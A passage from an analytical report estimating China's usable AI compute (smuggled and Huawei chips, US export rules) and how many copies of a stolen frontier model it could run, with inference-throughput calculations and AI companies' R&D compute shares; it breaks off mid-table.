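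However, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan did it, Chinese engineers can already link enough domestic chips for quite large experiments, and the deduction for poor links between chips should be small.

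Nvidia's refusal to service smuggled chips matters because they make up roughly a third of China's total compute by Epoch AI's median estimate, and a quarter of the compute inside the country by Zakaria's count.

Nobody has published a failure rate for these chips, so any deduction for unusable chips is a guess. Suppose that a fifth of the compute left after serving customers is unusable because the chips are broken, still in crates or on networks that are too slow. The 820,000 to 1.16 million B300e would shrink to between 660,000 and 930,000, which is 36% to 52% of what OpenAI has. For the project to get even that much, the state would have to take over nearly every spare chip in the country.

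### New chips from Huawei

The most secure source of additional compute is Huawei, since no foreign government can stop it from delivering chips to a Chinese project. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They multiply these two ratios and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

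The sevenfold difference between the B300 and the Ascend 950 is probably for 4-bit arithmetic. Somala and Bye also give the Ascend 950 half the performance of an H100, which would make a B300 worth 3.5 H100e instead of the usual 2.5. At the usual rate, a B300 is only five times as powerful as an Ascend 950. Huawei's chips for the year would then equal 300,000 B300e, compared with about 214,000 at seven to one, and Nvidia's lead in total output would be about 20 to 1.

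Other estimates are similar or lower. Writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300e in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes a much higher output, 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still puts Huawei's computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. If Huawei makes between 62,000 and 300,000 B300e in 2026, the full range of these estimates, a project that received all its AI chips from that year would gain between 3% and 17% of OpenAI's computing power.

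Memory is probably the tightest limit on Huawei's output. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the world's HBM, and US export controls restrict its sale to China. Chinese factories can therefore probably produce more processors than Huawei can turn into finished AI chips. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is developing its own HBM, and output could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028.

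SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's supplier TSMC, because export controls keep it from buying the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Somala and Bye think China is unlikely to have its own version of these machines until after 2030. In the meantime, Huawei plans to make its chips bigger, redesign them for 4-bit and similar number formats, and eventually stack layers of circuits. It aims to improve performance sevenfold over two generations of Ascend chips. But Huawei will not use stacking in its Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to use it.

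Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its planned SuperPoD systems connect 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia connects 72 at full speed within one rack. Fast links among thousands of chips would be too expensive, so Huawei uses fast links between neighbouring chips and slower ones between distant chips. This will do little to slow work that small groups of chips can handle, but chips in a large training run will spend more of their time waiting for data.

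Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both the performance of its chips and the compute it produces. Even with that lag, if Huawei makes as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2026, its annual output will have grown about 25-fold, and one year's production will exceed all the compute that Chinese users have now. A project that began in 2030 would be far less short of chips, in absolute terms, than one that began in 2027.

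### The case for faster growth

Some analysts expect China to add compute faster than the figures for Huawei suggest, partly because it has so much electricity. Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, but China has enough to make this drawback tolerable. According to the Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, the government has also raised energy subsidies for data centres and made AI a priority in its latest five-year plan, and investors plan to put $37 billion into a "data island" in Wuhu.

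Private investment is rising too. Aesop Academy (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, after about $25 billion in 2025. It could pay for most of this from its own profits. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives planned 2026 spending of $650 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, an average of more than $160 billion each. Even $70 billion is less than half that average, so Aesop Academy is generous in putting ByteDance in roughly the same tier as Meta and Microsoft. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years.

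Money and electricity are useful only if there are chips to buy. ByteDance is negotiating to buy millions of chips from the American company Qualcomm, so Chinese buyers still have foreign options besides Nvidia. The quickest legal way to add compute would be to buy Nvidia's H200, which the Commerce Department has allowed companies to export case by case since January 2026. IFP reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million of them by then. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so these orders would add about 800,000 B300e, increasing the compute inside China by 60%.

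That would change the prospects of a secret project more than several years of Huawei's current output. But China had bought none by April, apparently to protect its own chipmakers. Nvidia is also short of HBM. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, because both use the same kind of memory. That would give American customers a reason to object.

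### The American restrictions of November 2026

In November the United States acted against both cloud rental and smuggling. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19.

Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients. This affects the third of China's compute that is abroad. A cautious project would not have run the stolen model there anyway, so the rule takes little compute from it directly. The rule matters more because it makes it harder for Chinese companies to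 free chips at home by moving ordinary work abroad. If they lose the chips they now rent abroad, they will bring that work back to China, and the deduction for serving customers will grow.

How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on which licences the Commerce Department grants and what it considers significant. Enforcement may also be difficult because, as far as King knows, cloud companies do not tell the US government how much compute their Chinese customers rent.

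The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters, but exporters must report those sales. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the department then added seven Southeast Asian organisations to its Entity List on November 23, including Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to anyone on that list.

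These measures reduce the flow of smuggled chips but do not remove any already in China. They would hurt a secret project gradually, by making it harder to replace chips that fail.

Another provision affects new supply, because many Chinese firms design chips and pay foreign factories to make them. Those factories already had to presume that advanced chips from designers without American approval fall under the controls, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. The change will not affect the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei inside China.

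Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that if Washington fully enforced such restrictions and also stopped licensing H200s, the American lead over all the compute available to Chinese firms would be 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 6 to 1. Those firms would then have about half as much compute as they otherwise would. After 2027, the lead would depend mostly on China's own chip production. By 2030 it would reach 17 to 1 if that production grew slowly, but fall to 5 to 1 if it grew fast.

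Rhodium's alternative scenario is a deal in which Chinese firms rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. The lead would then fall to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, again depending on Chinese production. But much of the computing power China gained this way would be in American companies' data centres, where running a stolen American model would be riskiest.

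## How many copies of a research model a given stock of chips can run

The number of copies of a stolen model that a project can run depends on how much memory its chips have and how fast they can read that memory and do arithmetic. It also depends on the model's design, which can change the number more than tenfold on the same chips.

### What the chips do for each token

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. To produce each token, the chips work through the model's layers in order, reading each layer's weights and calculating with them. They also read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that the chips don't have to recompute them. Each copy of the model has its own cache, which grows as the text gets longer.

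Running many copies together on the same chips is called batching. It saves the chips from reading the weights again for each copy, but they still have to read every cache separately. If W is the size of the weights, C the size of one cache, n the number of copies and B the memory bandwidth, then:

tokens per second for each copy = B ÷ (W + n × C)

Each additional copy raises total output but slows all the copies a little, because the chips must also read the new copy's cache at every step.

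The chips' arithmetic speed sets a separate limit. For every token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use. If the model uses A weights per token and the chips can do P operations a second, all the copies together can write at most P ÷ (2 × A) tokens a second. Batching does not raise this limit, because the chips do the arithmetic for each copy separately.

Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast chips can write text, while arithmetic speed usually limits how fast they can read a prompt, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The chips can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, so they load the weights once for thousands of tokens.

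### The AI 2027 calculation

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, applies this reasoning to a model with 10 trillion weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up 5 terabytes (TB). Dean imagined running the model on a large chip that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 TB of memory, read 720 TB a second and do as much arithmetic as 100 H100s.

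The weights leave 12.8 TB of the unit's memory free. Dean reserved 1.8 TB for other purposes and calculated that the remaining 11 TB would hold the caches of 440 copies with an average context of 20,000 tokens. At every step the unit would read the weights and all the caches, a total of 16 TB. It can read 720 TB a second, so each copy would write 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second. A thousand units could run 440,000 copies.

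The same formula gives the speed for smaller batches on one unit:

| Copies on one unit | TB read per step | Tokens a second for each copy | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 143 | 143 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 137 | 1,370 |
| 200 | 10 | 72 | 14,400 |
| 440 | 16 | 45 | 19,800 |

The first few copies barely slow each other down. At 200 copies, the caches together are as large as the weights, and each copy runs at half the speed it would have alone. Beyond that point, most of the work an extra copy does is offset by the slowdown it causes in the others.

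To run each copy faster than 143 tokens a second, an operator has to split the model across several units, which can read different parts of it at the same time. In Dean's fastest example, ten units share one model and run only ten copies, at 1,350 tokens a second each. A thousand units set up this way would run 1,000 copies instead of 440,000. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would be about one-fifteenth as much.

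Dean's forecast for early 2027 lies between these extremes. In it, a leading American company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 units, or 400,000 H100e. The formula gives this speed if each model is spread over four units and serves 300 copies: 4 × 720 ÷ (5 + 300 × 0.025) = 230. For the end of 2027, Dean forecast 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, with 2.5 times as much hardware and a model shrunk to 2 trillion weights.

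These April 2025 forecasts describe a chip that did not exist, but comparable hardware now exists. A GB300 rack links 72 Nvidia chips and has about 20.7 TB of memory, which it can read at about 576 TB a second. It has more memory than Dean's unit and four fifths of the bandwidth.

The size of the caches is a weak point in the calculation. Dean gives the model 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. A simple cache would store two sets of 50,000 numbers for every layer and token, so 20,000 tokens would take up 250 gigabytes (GB) even at 4 bits a number. The 440 copies have only 25 GB each. Dean does not explain the difference, but cache compression could easily account for it. According to DeepSeek (2026), the caches of its newest model, V4.1 Flash, are 437 times smaller than those of its first model.

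Dean's model also looks very large for late 2026, at least compared with models whose sizes are public. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026). V4.1 Flash has 552 billion and uses 16 billion for each token it writes, yet DeepSeek reports that it does better than V4-Pro on benchmarks. The leading American models may be much larger, but their developers do not publish their sizes.

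Dean's assumed context of 20,000 tokens looks too short. DeepSeek's requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, roughly five times as many, in a two-hour sample that the company released in December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If the caches grew in proportion, one of Dean's units would hold about 90 copies instead of 440. A smaller model or a more compact cache could make up for this.

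More seriously, Dean considered only memory and bandwidth and did not check whether the chips could do the arithmetic. If a 10-trillion-weight model uses all its weights for every token, each token takes 20 trillion operations. At 230 tokens a second each, 300,000 copies would need 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, but 400,000 H100e provide only 0.8 × 10²¹ in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips that could do 4-bit arithmetic at twice that rate would be just fast enough, but they would have to run at 87% of their theoretical maximum, far above what operators achieve in practice. The forecast is realistic only if the model uses a small part of its weights for each token. Dean's "dense-equivalent" size allows for such a model, because Dean assumed that any design could be converted into an equivalent number of weights.

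### What 1.5 million H20s could run

Estimates of how many copies the roughly 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count could run can vary greatly depending on whether they are based on memory or processing speed. By its published specifications, an H20 has 96 GB of memory and reads 4 TB a second, both slightly more than an H100. But it does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion.

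About 186 H20s have the same memory as one of Dean's units, and together they read 744 TB a second, slightly more than the unit. China's H20s therefore match about 8,000 units in memory and bandwidth, twice as many as Dean assigned to the American company for early 2027. The H20 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, but IFP notes that chips of its generation can store weights in 4 bits and calculate with them in 8, which still gives the full saving in memory.

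If the project spread each model over 744 H20s, the equivalent of four units, it would have about 2,000 groups. Each group can read 2,976 TB a second, or 12.9 TB per step at 230 tokens a second. The weights take 5 TB of this, which leaves 7.9 TB, enough for the caches of 317 copies. All the groups together could run about 640,000 copies.

The arithmetic limit is much lower if the model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. The 1.5 million chips can do 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so at 20 trillion operations a token they could write at most 22 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 96,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, if every chip runs constantly at its rated maximum. At 40% of the maximum, the rate Dean assumes for training, the number falls to about 39,000.

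With a dense model, the project would also gain little by slowing the copies down. At 45 tokens a second per copy, memory and bandwidth would allow 3.5 million copies, but the chips' arithmetic capacity would still limit total output to 22 million tokens a second, enough for only about 490,000 copies. When arithmetic is the limit, halving the speed doubles the number of copies but leaves total output the same.

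The H20's slow arithmetic also slows copies down when they read, and researchers read a great deal, including code, logs and other copies' reports. Reading a 98,000-token prompt from scratch with Dean's model would take 186 H20s about 36 seconds, during which they could write nothing. But an agent's prompt is mostly text it has already read. In DeepSeek's sample, the chips could take 97.2% of the input from saved caches, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). At that rate, they would have to process only about 2,750 new tokens, which would take one second.

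### Sparse models and slow links

Most large models are now mixtures of experts rather than dense models. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its weights for each token. A 10-trillion-weight model that did the same would use 300 billion weights and 0.6 trillion operations per token, instead of the 20 trillion operations a dense model of that size would need.

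A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic much more than it reduces the amount of data the chips read from memory. Each copy in a large batch needs different experts, so with hundreds of copies the chips read almost all the weights at every step. The design therefore removes the H20's main weakness, its limited arithmetic, while keeping the benefit of its high memory bandwidth. The arithmetic limit rises from 96,000 copies to 3.2 million, and the 640,000 copies that bandwidth allows would use only a fifth of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

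If each cache were 2.5 GB instead of 25 GB, bandwidth would allow more copies, about 6.4 million. Arithmetic would then be the limit again, and the H20s could run about 1.3 million copies at 40% of their rated maximum speed.

These calculations treat 744 chips as one machine, but H20s have fast links only within servers of eight. Eight H20s hold 768 GB, so even one set of weights needs seven servers. In layer after layer of a mixture-of-experts model, the chips have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results. When the experts are in other servers, this traffic uses much slower connections.

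IFP looked at this problem for the H200, which also comes in groups of eight. Industry experts told IFP that running a typical large mixture-of-experts model at normal commercial speeds, from about 70 to more than 200 tokens a second, would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on such groups as on Nvidia's larger ones. For many models, the links become a serious problem only above 300 tokens a second, and they hardly matter at very low speeds.

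If the H20s lost the same factor of 2.5 to 5, they could run between about 130,000 and 260,000 copies of the sparse model at 230 tokens a second:

| What limits the H20s | Copies at 230 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth alone, 25 GB caches | 640,000 |
| Arithmetic, dense model, chips fully used | 96,000 |
| Arithmetic, dense model, chips 40% used | 39,000 |
| Arithmetic, sparse model, chips fully used | 3.2 million |
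| Bandwidth and slow links, sparse model, 25 GB caches | 130,000 to 260,000 |

The last row is the most realistic for a large modern model, though longer contexts would lower its figure and smaller caches would raise it. The project could also avoid much of the loss by running slower copies. Dean's view that communication between chips was unlikely to change the *AI 2027* curves much is too optimistic for a country with a million and a half chips in small servers, though it may be right for a company with specially designed hardware.

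### Measured results on Huawei chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 avoids the eight-chip problem by joining 384 Ascend 910C chips on one fast network, so a model can spread over hundreds of chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Huawei's measurements of the system running DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights. The tests varied the number of requests that each chip handled at once and kept the prompts at 4,096 tokens. One request counts here as one copy of the model.

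| Requests per chip | Tokens a second for each request | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 20 | 1,943 |
| 24 | 41 | 974 |
| 8 | 67 | 538 |

Making each copy a little over three times as fast reduced the number of copies by a factor of 12, so total output fell by a factor of 3.6.

At the slowest setting, the Huawei chip did nearly as well as Nvidia's chips. Zuo and colleagues cite published results of 1,850 and 2,325 tokens a second for the H800 and 2,172 for the H100, at similar speeds per request. The two higher Nvidia figures come from larger batches of 128. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) gives a slightly better figure for Huawei's chip, 2,400 tokens a second with 120 requests. Communication took about 36% of the time per token, even on a network built for this kind of work.

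The engineers had to convert the model to 8-bit integers, a format the Ascend chip handles well. The converted model scored about the same as the original on 16 benchmarks. A state that stole a model built for American chips would probably have to do a similar conversion, and this result suggests that the model need not lose much quality.

Both tests come from Huawei, which sells the system, and both are poor guides to how it would perform when running a research agent, because a 4,096-token prompt is short and 20 tokens a second is slow. Even the fastest setting, 67 tokens a second, is less than a third of the speed in the *AI 2027* forecast.

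The CloudMatrix test also shows a limit on speed that Dean's formula leaves out. R1 has 61 layers, and the chips have to finish one before they start the next. At the fastest setting, each layer took about 0.4 milliseconds. Dean's model, with 250 layers, would have to finish each one in about 0.02 milliseconds to write 230 tokens a second. A small helper model can speed this up by guessing the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass, but that would not close a twentyfold gap. Chinese hardware might therefore be unable to run a stolen model with that many layers at close to 230 tokens a second.

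### DeepSeek's production system

By the end of 2026 there was better evidence from DeepSeek, a Chinese company serving real customers. It published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's newer Ascend 950, along with the two-hour sample mentioned above. TechNode reports that the first token typically arrived after 0.28 seconds and that each request received about 138 tokens a second. That rate is twice the fastest in the CloudMatrix test, with prompts 24 times as long.

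DeepSeek did not disclose how many requests each chip was handling, but it published performance curves for the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B200 under identical test conditions. The approximate values come from 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, whose columnist read them off the charts. The speeds per request in this table are each chip's output divided by its number of requests.

| Requests per chip | Ascend 950, total tokens a second | Ascend 950, per request | B200, total tokens a second | B200, per request |
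|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9,900 | 39 | 27,600 | 108 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 71 | 23,800 | 186 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 131 | 17,900 | 280 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 213 | 10,500 | 328 |
| 8 | 2,700 | 338 | 2,900 | 363 |

A speed of 138 tokens a second corresponds to about 64 requests per chip, and 钛媒体 infers that DeepSeek operates at roughly this level. The inference is reasonable, although the test conditions differ somewhat from those of the live service.

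The column shows that the Ascend chip achieves 93% of the B200's output with eight requests at once and only 36% with 256. This comparison understates the B200's advantage, because the B200 also serves each request faster in every row. Comparing the chips at equal speed is more useful for someone who needs a certain number of copies running at a certain speed. At about 130 tokens a second per request, the Ascend handles 64 requests and the B200 about 200, so one B200 does the work of roughly three Ascend 950s.

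DeepSeek's revenue figures give nearly the same ratio. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that an Ascend chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour and a rival chip 318.1. 赵 thinks the rival is the B200 or the similar GB200. If customers pay the same price whichever chip serves them, the Ascend did 37% of the rival's work. It has only 18% of the B200's capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, but half its bandwidth. Counting in H100e would therefore understate the number of copies a stock of Ascend 950s could run by about half.

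The DeepSeek results also show that the number of copies depends heavily on the model. If an Ascend 950 handles 64 requests at once, 10,000 of them could generate text for 640,000 copies of V4.1 Flash at about 130 tokens a second each. By the bandwidth calculation, running that many copies of a 10-trillion-weight model would take all 1.5 million H20s, though each copy would run faster. Most of the difference comes from the model, since the two chips have about the same bandwidth. V4.1 Flash has one eighteenth as many weights, and its caches are far more compact.

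The 10,000 chips would not be quite enough, because other chips have to read the input. DeepSeek uses separate machines for reading and writing, and *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, by 卜, describes servers of eight chips that read prompts and linked groups of 64 to 128 chips that write responses. One DeepSeek cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day in this way. If its traffic resembles the December sample, nearly all of those tokens are input that the chips can load from saved caches, so at most a small share are the model's thinking.

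A state could reuse much of this work. DeepSeek's code is free for anyone to use, and it supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's. The parts that schedule requests and manage memory should work with many models, but engineers would have to rewrite other parts if the stolen model's design differed from DeepSeek's. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

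They also found that Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in versions with different amounts of working circuitry and memory, because many of its processors and memory stacks fall short of the intended specification. The version they tested had 128 GiB of memory. A project that took whatever Ascend chips it could get would have to fit its copies to a mixture of stronger and weaker chips, so it could not simply multiply DeepSeek's results by the number of chips.

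### From copies to researchers

Comparing copies with human researchers means comparing how fast they think. The only conversion in these sources is Dean's, which treats 230 tokens a second as about 20 times the speed of human thought. This puts a human at 11 or 12 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk. At 20 times human speed, the 300,000 copies in the *AI 2027* forecast would do as much thinking as 6 million people, and the 130,000 to 260,000 copies on the H20s would do as much as 2.6 to 5.2 million people.

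Copies can also work all 168 hours of the week. Counting 40 hours of work a week as one full-time researcher raises the H20 total to between 11 and 22 million.

These totals assume that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought. In practice, models reread files, try approaches that fail, and write out steps that an expert would skip. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a human for the same research, the total falls to 1.1 to 2.2 million, and if it needs a hundred times as many, to 110,000 to 220,000. Both factors are guesses, and the right one would vary by task. It might be close to one for writing routine code and very high for choosing a research direction. Some tasks are also beyond a weak researcher no matter how much time it has, and no number of copies would be enough for these.

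Speed and number are not interchangeable either. Twenty copies at normal human speed can try twenty approaches at once, while one copy at twenty times that speed can finish a long chain of reasoning in a day instead of three weeks. Copies of one model are also likely to have similar ideas, so the thousandth copy working on a problem probably adds much less than the tenth. Dean expects companies to shift towards fewer, faster copies for this reason. But on the Ascend 950, raising the speed of each copy from 39 to 338 tokens a second reduces total output by nearly three quarters.

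Many copies would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. A copy that thinks twenty times as fast as a human can plan a test in minutes and may then wait days for the result. It need not occupy a chip while it waits, because the operator can move its cache to ordinary storage and load it again later. DeepSeek keeps the caches of AI agents for three days, 卜 reports. If copies were active only a tenth of the time, hardware for 200,000 running copies could support 2 million research projects, provided the operator had enough other chips to run the experiments.

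Even if a model needs a hundred times as many tokens as a human, the H20s could do the work of more researchers than any AI company employs. Using them this way would take away little of the project's capacity for experiments, since they make up only about 7% of the compute inside China, measured by arithmetic speed. But many of them are probably serving customers already, and their owners would need other chips to replace them.

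## How AI companies divide computing power between running models and testing ideas

A project that ran its AI researchers on H20s would still have to decide how to use its other chips. AI companies already divide their chips between running models and testing ideas, and their accounts give some evidence of how they do it. Most of that evidence is about money, and it rarely separates one kind of research computing from another.

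### Final training runs and everything else

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. Epoch AI took these totals from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between about spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the middle of these ranges comes to about $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or about a tenth of the R&D total.

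The remaining $4.5 billion is two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this spending "experiments" and concludes that experiments account for most of AI companies' compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) includes in this category test runs at various scales, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. Epoch AI did not measure any of these directly but subtracted the cost of final runs from the R&D total, so any spending on final runs that it missed or underestimated counts as experiments.

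Still, the conclusion would change only if the final runs were several times as expensive as Epoch AI thinks. The accounting is also uncertain, but it matters less. OpenAI's documents listed $1 billion of research compute as a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the amount. Final runs took 12% of R&D compute if the $1 billion was the whole cost, and 8% if OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years.

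Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final training runs had cost. These took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's share is higher mainly because of its video generator, Hailuo. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though the cost of training the latest version is very uncertain, between $5 million and $51 million.

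The percentages for the Chinese companies are uncertain. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the year to September 2025, but Epoch AI's table of company spending lists $142 million for the last nine months of that period. One of these figures is probably wrong, and if the yearly total was above $141 million, final runs took less than 22.6% of it. Z.ai spent $183 million of its $216 million in the second half of the period studied. Some of that may have gone to final runs for models released too late for Denain and Wu to count, in which case Z.ai's 12.3% is too low.

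Both Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent several times as much on the rest of their R&D as on final runs, so whatever they learned from American companies did not spare them most of this work. Companies behind the leaders might still need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share of final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

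Experiments take a smaller share of the calculations than of the money. Chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs fail, and when researchers are looking for errors. Engineers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If OpenAI used its chips twice as efficiently in final runs as in the rest of its R&D, the final runs accounted for 18% of the R&D calculations but 10% of the money.

### The growing share for customers

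Companies also need compute to serve their customers. The table puts together several of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about the same | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
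| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies put most of their compute into R&D partly because they had few paying customers. Z.ai's revenue for the half-year was only $27 million. OpenAI's R&D share fell as its business grew, but its total compute grew more than fourfold during 2025, according to Epoch AI, so its R&D compute still roughly tripled. The $9 billion figure for 2025 is a projection that Epoch AI cites, and it is consistent with OpenAI's overall compute budget of about $17 billion.

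Anthropic's numbers in the table come from press reports, but their total can be checked against the prospectus it published in October 2026. The company spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the fourth quarter the company earned 67 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. Its revenue that quarter was about $2 billion, so the compute must have cost about $3 billion. Third-quarter spending was probably between the earlier quarterly level and the fourth quarter's, which puts the year's total between $6.5 billion and $8.3 billion. Epoch AI's $6.8 billion is near the bottom of that range.

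The published totals for 2026 do not show how computing power was split between running models and testing ideas. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, it spent 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid. At that rate, serving customers in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost about $7 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute spending, so the cost of serving them must have fallen a lot relative to what they pay.

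The share of compute left for research depends on how much cheaper it became to serve customers. If Anthropic still put 60% of its compute into R&D, serving customers cost it 19 cents per dollar of revenue. If its spending on R&D compute stayed at the 2025 average of about $1 billion a quarter, serving them cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue, and the R&D share fell to 18%. The true share is probably between 18% and 60%.

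Prices make these shares harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at a significantly higher price than under its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Each dollar spent on that compute bought fewer calculations than a dollar spent under those contracts. Anthropic's willingness to pay more also suggests that it was short of chips, even though it had more compute than any Chinese company.

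### Why another estimate puts experiments at 4%

In the forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean put research experiments at only 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply about two thirds. Their estimates for R&D as a whole are much closer, at 65% and 74% respectively. The experiment figures differ mainly because Dean and Epoch AI define experiments differently.

Dean attributed 40% of OpenAI's compute to training runs, 20% to synthetic data, 4% to experiments and 1% to models that helped staff with their research. The 40% includes attempts to train the next generation of models, whether or not they led to a release. Epoch AI counted only the final runs of released models, which used 7% of all compute, as training and called the rest experiments.

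The training Dean described accounts for just over half of the 40%. Dean mentioned one large training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, followed by two and a half months of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. OpenAI had the equivalent of 250,000 H100s on average that year, so these runs would have used 22% of its compute. Much of the other 18% may have gone to trial runs and failed runs, which a researcher would probably call experiments.

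If experiments are tests of research ideas, Dean's 4% is probably too low, and Epoch AI's remainder of two thirds is certainly too high if OpenAI generated much synthetic data. Subtracting Dean's 20% for synthetic data from that remainder leaves about 46%. Adding the unexplained 18% to Dean's 4% gives 22%. A reasonable guess for 2024 is 22% to 46%, though it depends on Dean's estimates, which did not come from OpenAI's accounts.

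### What a month of experiments buys

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 H100e for its experiments. Each can do up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a 30-day month has about 2.59 million seconds. Dean assumes in different places that chips achieve 30% or 40% of their maximum. At 30%, the laboratory can do this many operations in a month:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 2.59 × 10⁶ × 0.30 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵

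At 40%, it can do about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimates for two OpenAI models from 2024 show how many tests that would allow. Training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the smaller GPT-4o mini took between 1 × 10²⁴ and 1 × 10²⁵. The table uses the geometric mean of each range's endpoints and Epoch AI's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

| Size of each test | Operations | Tests a month | Cost of one test |
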